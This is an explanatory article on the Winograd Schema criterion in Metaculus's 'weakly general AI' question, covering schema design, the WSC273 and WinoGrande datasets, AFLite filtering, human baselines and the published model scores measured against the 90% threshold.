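# The Winograd Schema criterion in Metaculus's "weakly general AI" question

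## What the question requires and what a Winograd schema is

Metaculus is a website where users forecast whether or when particular events will happen, and the site pools their estimates into a community forecast. Its question 3479, "When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?", opened on 18 January 2020 and has drawn about 1,800 forecasters. For this question, a system is weakly general if it can pass four particular tests. The answer is the date on which someone first describes such a system in public.

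One of the four tests comes from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. Each item contains an ambiguous pronoun, and the machine has to pick what it refers to. In the best-known item, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large. A human reader sees at once that "it" means the trophy. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues recount in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that the programs that entered a public contest in 2016 did little better than chance.

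### The four requirements

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wanted to narrow a wide spread of expert opinion. (Metaculus lists the question's author by first name only.) In one survey he pointed to, half of AI researchers gave even odds of "high level machine intelligence" by 2040, while a fifth put that point at 2100 or later. His way round the vagueness was to define the system by tests, each of them easy for a typical college-educated person. A March 2023 copy of his text, which circulates as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), has these four:

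- The system can reliably pass a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human. The standard is the Loebner Silver Prize, the medal that a yearly chatbot contest reserved for a program its judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.
- It can score 90% or more on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge (the Winograd criterion, from here on).
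- It can reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT, the US college admissions exam, from about 2015 to 2020. It must work from images of the pages, and its training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams.
- It can learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

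The question requires only these four tasks. The Decoder, an AI news site, overstated the requirement when it wrote that weak general AI should manage all the tasks a typical college graduate finds easy.

The criteria also differ in difficulty. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the Turing test is the hardest because it alone is adversarial, with a person actively trying to expose the machine. It may also be the hardest to adjudicate. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous", so a ruling on question 3479 will probably have to rely on some equivalent test. Several phrases in the Winograd criterion are open to interpretation too, although it looks simpler because it only requires a certain percentage on a multiple-choice test.

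### The Winograd criterion, phrase by phrase

The threshold is "90% or more", so exactly 90% is enough. Each item has two possible answers, so blind guessing scores 50% on average. A system that solves a fraction *k* of the items and guesses the rest has an expected score of *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which reaches 0.9 when *k* is 0.8. A system could therefore pass by solving four items in five and guessing the fifth. The challenge's designers had a stricter standard in mind. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the designers, expect people to score close to 100% and hold that a machine scoring much lower does not have human-level ability. However, the software company Nuance Communications also used 90% as the threshold for a $25,000 prize in the 2016 contest.

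Anthony put no limit on how a system gets to 90%. The SAT requirement, by contrast, caps the number of exams in the training data, and the Atari requirement caps the hours of play. Read literally, the Winograd criterion allows a system that its developers fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of similar problems, or even one whose training data included the test items themselves. The only word in the criterion that could support an objection is "robust".

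Anthony left that word undefined. It most naturally means a version of the test that a machine can't pass with shortcuts. The timing supports this reading, because a fine-tuned model had scored above 90% on the original expert-written sentences in November 2019, two months before the question opened. It would have been odd to set a future requirement that a specialised system had already met. This is an inference about his motive, but it fits his example, WinoGrande, which was then a new dataset of about 44,000 crowd-written problems. Its makers had filtered out many problems that could be solved from simple statistical cues.

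WinoGrande follows an "e.g.", so it is only an example, and a system that falls short on it could still qualify through another test. That test must be a "comparable data set" on which human performance is at 90% or above. The human threshold is a check on the quality of the test. If educated people agreed with the answer key only 80% of the time, a machine scoring 90% would be matching the quirks of the key, not reading better than they do. There is no such threshold for "comparable". It might refer to format, difficulty, size or all of these, and whoever rules on the question will have to choose.

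### One system, and who decides

All four abilities must belong to a single "unified" system. This requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of specialised programs behind one interface. For example, Anthony says the system should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or a Winograd schema question, or report its progress aloud while it plays a game. He adds that he doesn't mean this as a further test of introspection.

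For the Winograd criterion, the requirement that a single system meet every criterion matters more than the exact percentage. A model that only resolves pronouns could score 99% without bringing the question any closer to resolution. It is less clear whether a general model would qualify if it reached 90% only after its developers fine-tuned a separate copy on WinoGrande, since the copy may not count as the same system that plays the game and takes the SAT. The clause about cobbled-together parts counts against it, but Anthony did not address the case.

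In 2013 several researchers, including Charles Ortiz, suggested that entrants to the Winograd Schema Challenge should have to explain their answers, to guard against programs that answered correctly without any common sense. Anthony's version of this requirement is much weaker, because the system has to be able to give an explanation but nobody has to grade it.

Either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria is enough to resolve the question. No outside body has to run the tests. If people dispute a claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing settle it by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day the system and its capabilities first became public, even if that was long before the ruling.

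### Changes to the wording and the forecast

The requirements seem to have stayed the same. Forum users who quoted the question in 2020 gave the same four items, word for word, as the March 2023 copy, and the same clause on unity. But the tests, which defined "an artificial general intelligence" in 2020, defined an "AI system" by 2023, and the title had become "weakly general". The new name is more accurate. Metaculus has a separate question on the "first general AI system", for which the median forecast in autumn 2026 was November 2030.

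A later forum comment quotes only three requirements and omits the Winograd one, more likely because a line was lost in copying than because Anthony had dropped it. The comment dates from March 2023 or later, since it mentions Microsoft's claim that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* still counted four requirements in May 2023.

The forecast's largest known swing came early, when the median fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. Stored copies of Metaculus's pages record later forecasts. The middle half of the forecast is the range between its lower and upper quartiles.

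| Source and date of copy | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, by January 2025 | 11 December 2026 | September 2025 to October 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | December 2025 to May 2030 |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | January 2026 to June 2030 |
| Anthony, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | not shown |
| Metaculus, by November 2025 | 10 November 2027 | not shown |
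| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
| Metaculus, by 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

From January 2025 to June 2026, the median forecast moved about eighteen months later, but nearly as much time passed, so at each point forecasters put the event 20 to 24 months ahead. In the summer and early autumn of 2026, the median moved nine months earlier, to less than a year away.

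The question was open in the October copy, which showed a live forecast for it and no "Resolved" label, while other questions on the same list had one. There has been no sign of a resolution since, so it appears to be still open in December 2026. It formally closes on 1 January 2200. The lower quartile of the October forecast, 23 September 2026, has passed, but forecasters who chose early dates could still be right, because a later ruling could pick a system from before then.

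### What a Winograd schema is

A Winograd schema consists of two almost identical sentences. Swapping a word or two turns one into the other, and the swap reverses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, add that the reader must need world knowledge and reasoning to settle it. The trophy sentence is one half of such a pair:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
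- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

With "large", the pronoun means the trophy, but "small" makes it mean the suitcase. Grammar allows either reading in both sentences, so the reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small. The two sentences of a pair are often called twins.

The name honours Terry Winograd, whose 1972 doctoral thesis contained an example about city councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence. Other schemas need different knowledge. In one, a sack of potatoes is either above or below a bag of flour, and the reader has to work out which one someone must move first. In another, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to say who is hurt, or who is ungrateful. Kocijan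 and colleagues note that this schema also depends on culture, because it might not work in a country where college is nearly free.

Levesque wanted a better test than the Turing test, which requires a machine to invent a false identity, including details such as its height and parents. He saw no reason why a thinking machine should have to lie. Free conversation also lets a program dodge questions with jokes and changes of subject, and judges disagree about what they have seen. A 2014 result supported his objections when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 30% of its judges that it was human, according to Commonsense Reasoning, the challenge's website. Kocijan and colleagues call the chatbot clearly non-intelligent, and they also think little of the Loebner contest. A schema test is scored against an answer key, so it needs no judges, and the machine doesn't have to pretend to be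 human. Question 3479 includes both the Turing test and the test that Levesque hoped would replace it.

For a pair of sentences to count as a schema, it has to meet six conditions:

1. The sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. Read naturally and in isolation, they give the pronoun different referents.
4. The kinds of thing a word can describe do not settle the answer. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails, since pills can't be pregnant.
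5. Word association does not settle it either. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that a reader doesn't notice the ambiguity.

Much of the protection against cheating comes from the paired form. The designers planned to pick one twin from each pair at random and ask only about that one. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun would answer "the suitcase" for both trophy sentences, which is right for "small" and wrong for "large". Any rule that ignores the word that changes gives both twins the same answer. Because the correct answers are opposite, the rule is right on exactly one twin and has a one-half chance of success when the twin is chosen at random. On 100 such items it would average 50 correct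 with a standard deviation of 5, so a score of 90 would be eight standard deviations above the average and virtually impossible.

This argument covers only rules that ignore the changed word. A program that uses the changed word and associates racecars with "fast" can still do well without any reasoning, and only the fourth and fifth conditions guard against this. Those conditions have proved hard to check, so a machine's answers are easy to mark, but it is hard to judge whether the test is good. It is unclear where facts about word meaning end and common sense begins, and which body of text to search for word associations that would disqualify a schema. Levesque suggested Google, but its results differ between users and change over time. Kocijan and colleagues concede that only the first two conditions are easy to verify.

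The sixth condition caused a different problem because English restricts what a pronoun can refer to in ways that common sense cannot override. For example, if a text says that Barbara has two sons and then that Ann has no children, "Her children are in elementary school" still sounds like a remark about Ann. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the standard collection in the summer of 2010, discarded several candidates because he and his colleagues could find no natural way to phrase them. He wrote about three schemas an hour. At that pace, experts could produce a few hundred sentences, but researchers soon wanted far more, and some turned to untrained writers.

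## Which tests count as a robust version

Whoever rules on the Winograd criterion has to choose a dataset before looking at any score. In practice, the choice is between the original expert-written sentences and WinoGrande.

### The original 273 sentences

The original challenge is usually given as a set of 273 sentences called WSC273. According to Kocijan and colleagues, Levesque's first paper contained 18 schemas, Davis added 89, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff suggested four. David Bender and others later contributed more. The collection has since grown to 285 sentences, but many researchers still report scores on the first 273 to keep their results comparable with older ones.

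The rules excluded sentences that word association can solve, but nobody enforced this systematically. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, checked by showing three people only the clause with the pronoun and the two candidate nouns. For 37 sentences (13.6% of the set), all three saw a strong association with one noun and none with the other. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People repair roofs, not trees, so a program can find the answer without understanding what happened. The annotators disagreed on another 42 sentences, so 37 is a conservative count.

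A program that solved all 37 of these sentences by association and guessed the other 236 would average 155 correct answers, or 57%, which is well short of 90%. But the sentences may also contain cues that people don't notice. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for such cues in *Back to Square One*, using RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019. They fine-tuned it on WinoGrande and then tested it on versions of the original sentences with so much removed that no person could answer sensibly. The model got 61% right with both candidate nouns deleted, and 65% with only the part around the pronoun left. Without the 37 associative sentences, the figures were 58% and 60%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. Memorization may explain some of this, since the sentences circulate online, but the rest points to cues that the annotators missed.

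The answer key itself is reliable. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took 200 of the Winograd questions and inspected those that at least one of several models had got wrong. They found five that were badly written and none with a wrong answer in the key. Five is a minimum, because they didn't inspect the questions that every model got right.

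### How WinoGrande came about

In *WINOGRANDE*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) set out to make a version that was much larger and harder to solve by shortcuts. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 40 cents for each pair of twin sentences they wrote. People who write such sentences from scratch tend to repeat themselves, so each worker received a random article from the how-to site WikiHow and had to use a word from it. Each sentence had to be 15 to 30 words long, and twins had to share at least 70% of their words. Some pairs are about two people of the same gender, others about two physical objects. A blank replaces the pronoun, and the reader chooses which of the two names or nouns fills it.

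The workers wrote about 77,000 questions, and three other workers checked each one. A question passed if most of the three chose the intended answer, if they agreed that one option was clearly more plausible, and if the answer couldn't be guessed from the words near the blank. About 53,000 passed.

Such checks can find a fault in a single question, but not a pattern that runs through thousands of them. For this the team wrote a filtering algorithm, AFLite. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a text. If a very simple classifier can predict the answer from a question's embedding, AFLite treats the question as too easy to exploit and removes it. The steps are:

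1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 5,000 of the questions, use another 1,000 to check the training, and discard all 6,000.
2. Compute an embedding with this model for each of the remaining 47,000 questions.
3. Draw 10,000 questions at random, train a linear classifier on their embeddings (it can only weigh the numbers and add them up), and have it predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with fresh draws.
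4. Score each question by the share of predictions about it that were correct.
5. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, leaving in any that score below 0.75.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until a round removes fewer than 500 questions, or until fewer than 10,000 remain.

AFLite removed, for example, a pair about a monkey who loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found "them" exciting, or dull in the other version. A program can solve both versions just by matching the positive words, "exciting" and "loved", and the negative words, "dull" and "ignored". AFLite kept a pair about Robert, who woke up at nine, and Samuel, who woke up at six, so "he" had less time, or more, to get ready for school. Word matching doesn't help there, because the reader has to know that getting up later leaves less time.

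AFLite kept 12,282 questions, about a quarter of those it processed. The team split them into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for development (checking a model while building it) and 1,767 for the final test. They also released the rejected questions as extra training data, bringing the training set to 40,938 and the whole dataset to 43,972. Most of the 44,000 problems therefore failed the filter, and only a score on the development or test set is relevant to the criterion.

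A score of 90% requires at least 1,591 correct answers on the test set, or 1,141 on the development set. The team kept the test answers private, so researchers often report development scores instead, as *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) points out. The two sets went through the same filter, and Anthony's wording doesn't distinguish between them.

### Whether the filter made it robust

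WinoGrande's extra protection against shortcuts comes mainly from removing questions, so it depends on how well the AFLite algorithm selected the questions to delete. Epoch AI's *WinoGrande*, a short description of the benchmark by a research group that tracks AI progress, instead credits the benchmark's carefully constructed wrong answers with discouraging shortcuts.

Sakaguchi and colleagues compared the embeddings of questions whose answer is the first option with those of questions whose answer is the second. They measured the gap by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Filtering with RoBERTa embeddings reduced it from 2.53 to 0.12. Deleting questions at random reduced it only to 2.51, and a filter based on the statistics of individual words reduced it to 2.42. The drop to 0.12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured the gap on the same embeddings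 they used for filtering, which almost guaranteed a large fall.

Their other check is more convincing. They trained models on little more than the words that follow the blank, such as "is too large", to see whether these were enough. RoBERTa scored 50.0% on the test set and BERT, an older model from Google, scored 51.9%, both close to guessing. When Elazar and colleagues tried their damaged sentences on WinoGrande, the model got about 53% right, compared with 61% and 65% on WSC273. On this evidence WinoGrande is clearly more robust than WSC273, at least for questions that have a twin, since the rest were left out.

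*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta et al., 2020), whose authors include three of WinoGrande's four creators, sets out the theory behind AFLite. Let *S* be a set of questions, Φ a way of turning them into numbers, and *M* a family of classifiers. The bias *R*(Φ, *S*, *M*) is the best accuracy that classifiers from *M* can reach on held-out questions using only the numbers Φ produces. An ideal filter would find the subset, above some minimum size, with the lowest *R*. There are too many subsets to try, so AFLite approximates the ideal by removing the most predictable questions in batches.

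A dataset is therefore robust only relative to a particular Φ and *M*. For WinoGrande, Φ was the embeddings from one 2019 model, and *M* was linear classifiers. A newer model could well detect cues that those embeddings didn't capture. Sakaguchi and colleagues seem to have accepted this, since they called for datasets that evolve with the models.

AFLite works when the cues are known. Le Bras and colleagues planted artificial cues in three quarters of a synthetic dataset, and AFLite removed most of the affected examples while leaving a problem that a more powerful classifier could still solve properly. But nobody has a list of the cues in WinoGrande, and Elazar and colleagues call it "unclear how artifact-free the dataset is". AFLite's score also measures only how predictable an answer is, so it can't distinguish a question with a superficial cue from one that is simply easy.

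### Defective questions and missing twins

Kocijan and colleagues give several examples of plainly bad questions that remained in the filtered set. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say who had terrible nerves, which can be answered by word association. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because the (blank) were square, but the sentence has already described the tablecloths as square. In a third, two men choose a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them", a phrase whose meaning is unclear.

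While rewording all 1,267 WinoGrande development questions for another experiment, Gevers and colleagues found 82 (6.5%) that broke the rules for Winograd schemas or had faults such as bad grammar, and one annotator had doubts about 22 more. A system that got all 104 wrong and everything else right would still score 91.8%, above the required 90%. The error rate doesn't show that WinoGrande is worse than the original Winograd questions, of which Vendrow and colleagues found only 2.5% defective, because Gevers and colleagues also rejected questions that word association can solve. By that standard, the 37 associative sentences in WSC273 would count as defective too.

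The missing twins are a more serious departure from the original design. AFLite scores each question separately, so it often removes one twin and keeps the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the filtered questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues recounted and got 56%. The higher figure is probably right, because Elazar and colleagues found twins for only 568 of the 1,267 development questions, leaving 55% without one.

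A rule that ignores the changed word gets only half of the paired questions right, but it can do better on questions without twins. Questions without twins also seem to be easier. The RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained scored 78.3% on the whole development set but 71.5% on the questions with twins, which implies about 84% on the others. A system's overall score on WinoGrande is therefore probably higher than its score would be on complete pairs alone.

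### What people score

Anthony requires human performance of at least 90% on any alternative to WinoGrande. The published figure for WinoGrande itself is 94%, which Sakaguchi and colleagues measured by taking the majority answer of three crowd workers on each question. If each worker is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). This equals 0.94 when *p* is about 0.85, so a single worker might score below 90%. Individual accuracy is probably higher than 85%, because people tend to get the same bad questions wrong, but WinoGrande might still miss Anthony's threshold if the threshold applied to individuals.

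Human scores on WSC273 vary more:

- 86.5%, which another research team mentioned in a footnote without describing its method. Kocijan and colleagues call it anomalous.
- 92.1%, from a 2015 study by David Bender that used 143 items.
- 96.5%, from the crowd workers whom Sakaguchi and colleagues recruited.

The lowest figure would disqualify WSC273 if a judge took it at face value, but an unexplained number in a footnote is a poor reason to reject a dataset. The highest figure is useful because it comes from the same pool of workers as the 94%. The gap of 2.5 points suggests that WinoGrande's questions are slightly less clear than the experts' sentences. People score a little above 90% on both datasets, so the human threshold is no reason to prefer either one.

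### Strict and loose readings

On a strict reading, "robust" means that someone has systematically removed the shortcuts, and "comparable" means similar to WinoGrande in size and filtering. WinoGrande's test and development sets qualify. WSC273 doesn't, because it is unfiltered and contains at least 37 sentences that break its own rules. Anthony named WinoGrande, so a score on it counts, though one could object that it is hardly a Winograd Schema Challenge when over half its filtered questions lack a twin. Its flaws do affect what a score means.

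On a loose reading, any schema-style test on which people reach 90% counts. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes most of the candidates.

| Dataset | Size | Human score | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, filtered test and development sets | 1,767 and 1,267 | 94% | Yes | Yes |
| WSC273 | 273 | 86.5% to 96.5% | No | Yes |
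| WNLI, also used in the SuperGLUE benchmark | 145 in the test set | 96% to 100% | No | Yes |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution | 1,886 | 95% | No | Doubtful |
| Pronoun Disambiguation Problems | 122 | 90% to 92.5% | No | Doubtful |

WNLI is the best alternative to WSC273 because its test questions come from schemas that the experts had not released before. Thirty undergraduates wrote the Definite Pronoun Resolution set under looser rules, and word association is enough to solve several of its sentences, such as one in which lions eat zebras because "they" are predators. The Pronoun Disambiguation Problems come from novels and newspapers and have no twin sentences.

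Meeting the human threshold doesn't by itself make a test comparable. People score 95% on WinoGender, for example, but it was designed to detect gender bias in models, not to measure how well they resolve pronouns. WinoFlexi, a smaller crowd-written collection, is a closer match but has no established human score.

The strict reading fits the wording better, since the word "robust" adds almost nothing under the loose one. A score of 90% on WinoGrande's test set would satisfy both readings. To count a system that reached 90% only on WSC273, a judge would have to accept a test without the protection that Anthony's example was designed to add.

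## Whether any system has scored 90%

Systems have scored above 90% on both datasets. One did so on WSC273 in 2019, and at least two have done so on WinoGrande's filtered questions, the first in 2021. However, their developers had fine-tuned all three on WinoGrande's training questions, and question 3479 is about a general system. General-purpose models have clearly passed 90% on the original expert-written sentences, but there is little published evidence of how they score on WinoGrande.

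### The score record

Most of the scores below come from Kocijan and colleagues' history. Sakaguchi and colleagues ran the two 2018 systems on WinoGrande. The last two rows come from *ST-MoE* (2022), a paper on a very large Google language model, and LLM Stats' *Winogrande*, a running list of published results. "Fine-tuned" here means fine-tuned on pronoun problems.

| Date | System | Fine-tuned? | WSC273 | WinoGrande |
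|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Rule-based program that searches the web | No | 57.1% | 49.6% |
| 2018 | Early neural language models | No | 63.7% | 50.9% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% | – |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% | – |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes | 90.1% | 79.1% |
| March 2020 | T5, 3 billion parameters | Yes | – | 84.6% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% | 77.7% |
| 2020 | UnifiedQA | Yes | – | 89.4% |
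| 2021 | UNICORN | Yes | – | 91.3% |
| 2022 | ST-MoE-32B | Yes | – | 96.1% (development set) |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | No | – | 87.5% |

The fine-tuned systems' other WinoGrande scores are from the test set. The GPT scores are probably from the development set, because the test answers are private.

Scores on WSC273 rose from 72.5% to 90.1% in six months, more because of a better model than better training data. Sakaguchi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on the older Definite Pronoun Resolution set and got 83.1%, about 11 points more than BERT had reached with the same data. Switching to WinoGrande's training questions added the other seven points.

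Systems took longer to reach 90% on WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues extrapolated from RoBERTa's results that models of that time would need over 118,000 training questions to match people, nearly three times as many as the dataset has. Larger models reached 90% without the extra questions. RoBERTa had 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), UNICORN 11 billion and ST-MoE-32B 269 billion. UNICORN's training was also more varied, since its developers trained it on five other commonsense datasets before WinoGrande.

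Sources give three different figures for UNICORN. Kocijan and colleagues give 91.3% in a table and 91.2% in their text. UNICORN answered 1,613 of 1,767 questions correctly, which is 91.28%, so they probably rounded one figure and truncated the other. The developers' own paper, *UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021), gives 86.6%. This is the area under a learning curve, which WinoGrande's official leaderboard used for ranking, not an accuracy, so it doesn't show that UNICORN fell short of 90%.

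To get this area, entrants train a model separately on five sets of 160 to 40,938 questions, each about four times as large as the one before. The area is the average height of the curve through the five accuracies, with training size on a logarithmic scale. *TTTTTackling WinoGrande Schemas* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reported test accuracies of 68.3%, 70.5%, 77.6%, 82.4% and 84.6% for a T5 model. These give an area of 76.7%, so the leaderboard figure is about eight points below the model's highest accuracy. The Winograd criterion asks for a score of 90%, which most naturally means accuracy, so 91.3% is the right figure for UNICORN.

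Lists of "Winograd" scores can also mislead by ranking results from different datasets together. OpenCodePapers' list *coreference resolution on winograd schema* ranks RoBERTa's 90.1% below 93.8% for a fine-tuned T5 model and 96.6% for ST-MoE-32B. RoBERTa's score is for WSC273, but ST-MoE-32B's is for the version in the SuperGLUE benchmark, which has different test questions and a yes-or-no format. Both datasets qualify on the loose reading.

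### Choices that move a score

Fine-tuning makes the largest difference. RoBERTa scored 50.4% on WinoGrande's test set, no better than guessing, after training on 160 questions, and 79.1% after training on all 40,938. It also scored at chance when Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it only on the 9,248 questions that had survived the AFLite filter. RoBERTa's success therefore depended on training on questions that the filter had rejected as too easy to exploit.

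The best WinoGrande score that *ST-MoE* lists without fine-tuning is 73.4%, nearly 23 points below its own fine-tuned score of 96.1%. The scores belong to different models, so fine-tuning doesn't account for the whole gap. *ST-MoE* also points out that fine-tuning requires a different model for each task. This counts against fine-tuning under the "unified" clause.

Few-shot prompting improves scores less than fine-tuning but leaves the model unchanged. GPT-3 scored 73.2% on WinoGrande with one solved example in its prompt and 77.7% with more.

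Likelihood scoring avoids asking the model a question at all. The tester fills the blank with each option in turn and computes how probable the model finds each complete sentence. For a sentence of words *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, this is the product of the probabilities of each word given the words before it:

*P*(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) = *P*(*w*₁) × *P*(*w*₂ | *w*₁) × … × *P*(*w*ₙ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

The option that makes the sentence more probable counts as the model's answer. For the trophy example, the tester compares the probabilities of "because the trophy is too large" and "because the suitcase is too large", each after the same opening. A model can score well this way even if it can't follow instructions or give a usable reply.

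Lin and colleagues measured how much a related method adds. They gave T5 two versions of each question, one for each option, and had it label each one "entailment" or "contradiction". Without any training on WinoGrande, it often gave both versions the same label or produced some other word, and it scored 50.6%. Comparing the probabilities of the labels instead raised the score to 60.8%. After fine-tuning on the full training set, the gain was much smaller, from 84.0% to 85.4%, presumably because the model had learned to give usable labels. Using "true" and "false" as the labels raised the score further, to 86.5%.

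Differences of a point or two between published scores may therefore come from the testing method. The system also has to converse with a judge, so it should be able to answer in words, which makes a likelihood score weaker evidence that it meets the criterion than a score from written answers.

Chat models can also write out their reasoning before they answer, and nearly all recent tests let them.

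The choice between the development and test sets matters little. Developers choose settings based on the development score, which slightly inflates it. Lin and colleagues' model scored 85.4% on the development set and 84.6% on the test set, and RoBERTa's two scores differ by 0.2 points. A difference this small could not bring ST-MoE-32B's 96.1% below 90%.

### The margin at 90%

A system needs 246 correct answers to reach 90% on WSC273, because 90% of 273 is 245.7. RoBERTa scored 90.1% by answering 246 correctly, and one more mistake would have lowered its score to 89.7%.

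If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error of a score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the system's true accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. The last column below gives the chance that a system with a true accuracy of 88% reaches the threshold by luck.

| Test | Correct answers needed | Standard error at 90% | Chance that an 88% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
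| WSC273 | 246 of 273 | 1.8 points | About 16% |
| WinoGrande, development set | 1,141 of 1,267 | 0.8 points | About 1% |
| WinoGrande, test set | 1,591 of 1,767 | 0.7 points | About 0.4% |

Kocijan and colleagues defend small tests by arguing that 100 questions are plenty to distinguish a system that scores 50% from people who score 95%. They are right, but WSC273 is too small to distinguish 88% from 90%. RoBERTa's 95% confidence interval runs from about 86.6% to 93.7%. UNICORN's runs from about 90.0% to 92.6%, so its true accuracy was probably above 90%, though only slightly. ST-MoE-32B scored more than seven standard errors above the threshold, so there is no real doubt that its true accuracy exceeds 90%.

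The criterion requires only a score, however, not a level of statistical confidence. Read literally, it sets the minimum at 246 correct answers. Sampling error matters more for judging whether the system would do as well on new questions of the same kind.

### General-purpose models on WinoGrande

GPT-4's 87.5% is about 32 correct answers short, if OpenAI used the development set. In May 2026 it was still the highest of the 21 scores on LLM Stats, ahead of Cohere's Command R+ with 85.4% and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B with 85.1%. (The summary on the same page still gives 59.4% to 79.1% as the current best, a range that dates from 2019.)

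The list leaves out fine-tuned systems such as UNICORN, and it may also lack an important general-purpose system, Google's PaLM 2. That model, also from 2023, reportedly scored 90.9% with a few solved examples in its input. This would be the most direct evidence that a general model has met the criterion on Anthony's own example, so a judge should check the figure and the test set in Google's technical report. Even if the figure is correct, it exceeds 90% by only about one standard error.

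A model from March 2023 still leads the list in 2026, which suggests that the leading developers have mostly stopped publishing WinoGrande scores for their best models. The missing scores don't show that any model has reached 90%, because developers can drop a test for various reasons. One possible reason is that the test is "saturated", meaning that models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. According to Vendrow and colleagues, scores on a benchmark usually level off at around 90% to 95%, researchers blame the remaining errors on bad questions, and developers move on to harder tests.

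Current models would very probably pass, since they are far more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4, which was only 2.5 points short. The main reason for caution is that some WinoGrande questions are defective. A developer could settle the matter cheaply by testing a current model on the 1,267 development questions and publishing the result.

### General-purpose models on the original sentences

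The evidence on the expert-written sentences is much better. In January 2025 Vendrow and colleagues removed five badly written questions and tested 24 models on the remaining 195. They provided no solved examples. They told ordinary chat models to think step by step, but not models such as OpenAI's o1, which already reason at length before answering.

On 195 questions, 90% means at least 176 correct answers, or at most 19 errors. These are some of the results:

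| Model | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 3 | 98.5% |
| o1, high reasoning effort | 5 | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 96.4% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 8 | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 12 | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16 | 91.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 | 88.7% |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 80.0% |

Nineteen of the 24 models passed. Removing the five faulty questions helped only slightly. The average model made 16.6 errors on the original 200 questions and 15.0 on the cleaned set, so about a tenth of the errors came from faulty questions. Fourteen of the 19 would have passed on the original 200 even if they had got all five faulty questions wrong.

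It also doesn't matter much that the researchers used only part of the collection, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have needed to answer only 54 of the other 78 questions correctly (69%) to reach 246 on the full 273.

Vendrow and colleagues didn't run the same models without step-by-step reasoning, so the results don't show how much it contributed. Reasoning models did not always do better. OpenAI's o3-mini made 14 errors even at high reasoning effort, more than GPT-4o.

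Most of the models, including o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, failed on one sentence, in which someone who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it" gets full of ink. The models answered that "it" is the pen, but the correct answer is the coffee. Word association probably misled them, since pens are normally full of ink. Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the set to expose such failures, and they count any score below 100% as unreliable. Question 3479 is more lenient, since a model can get this sentence and 18 others wrong and still pass.

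The team has published its code as MadryLab's *Platinum Benchmarks*, so anyone with access to a newer model can repeat the test. The code also has an option to include the faulty questions, which would answer any objection that the cleaned set is too easy.

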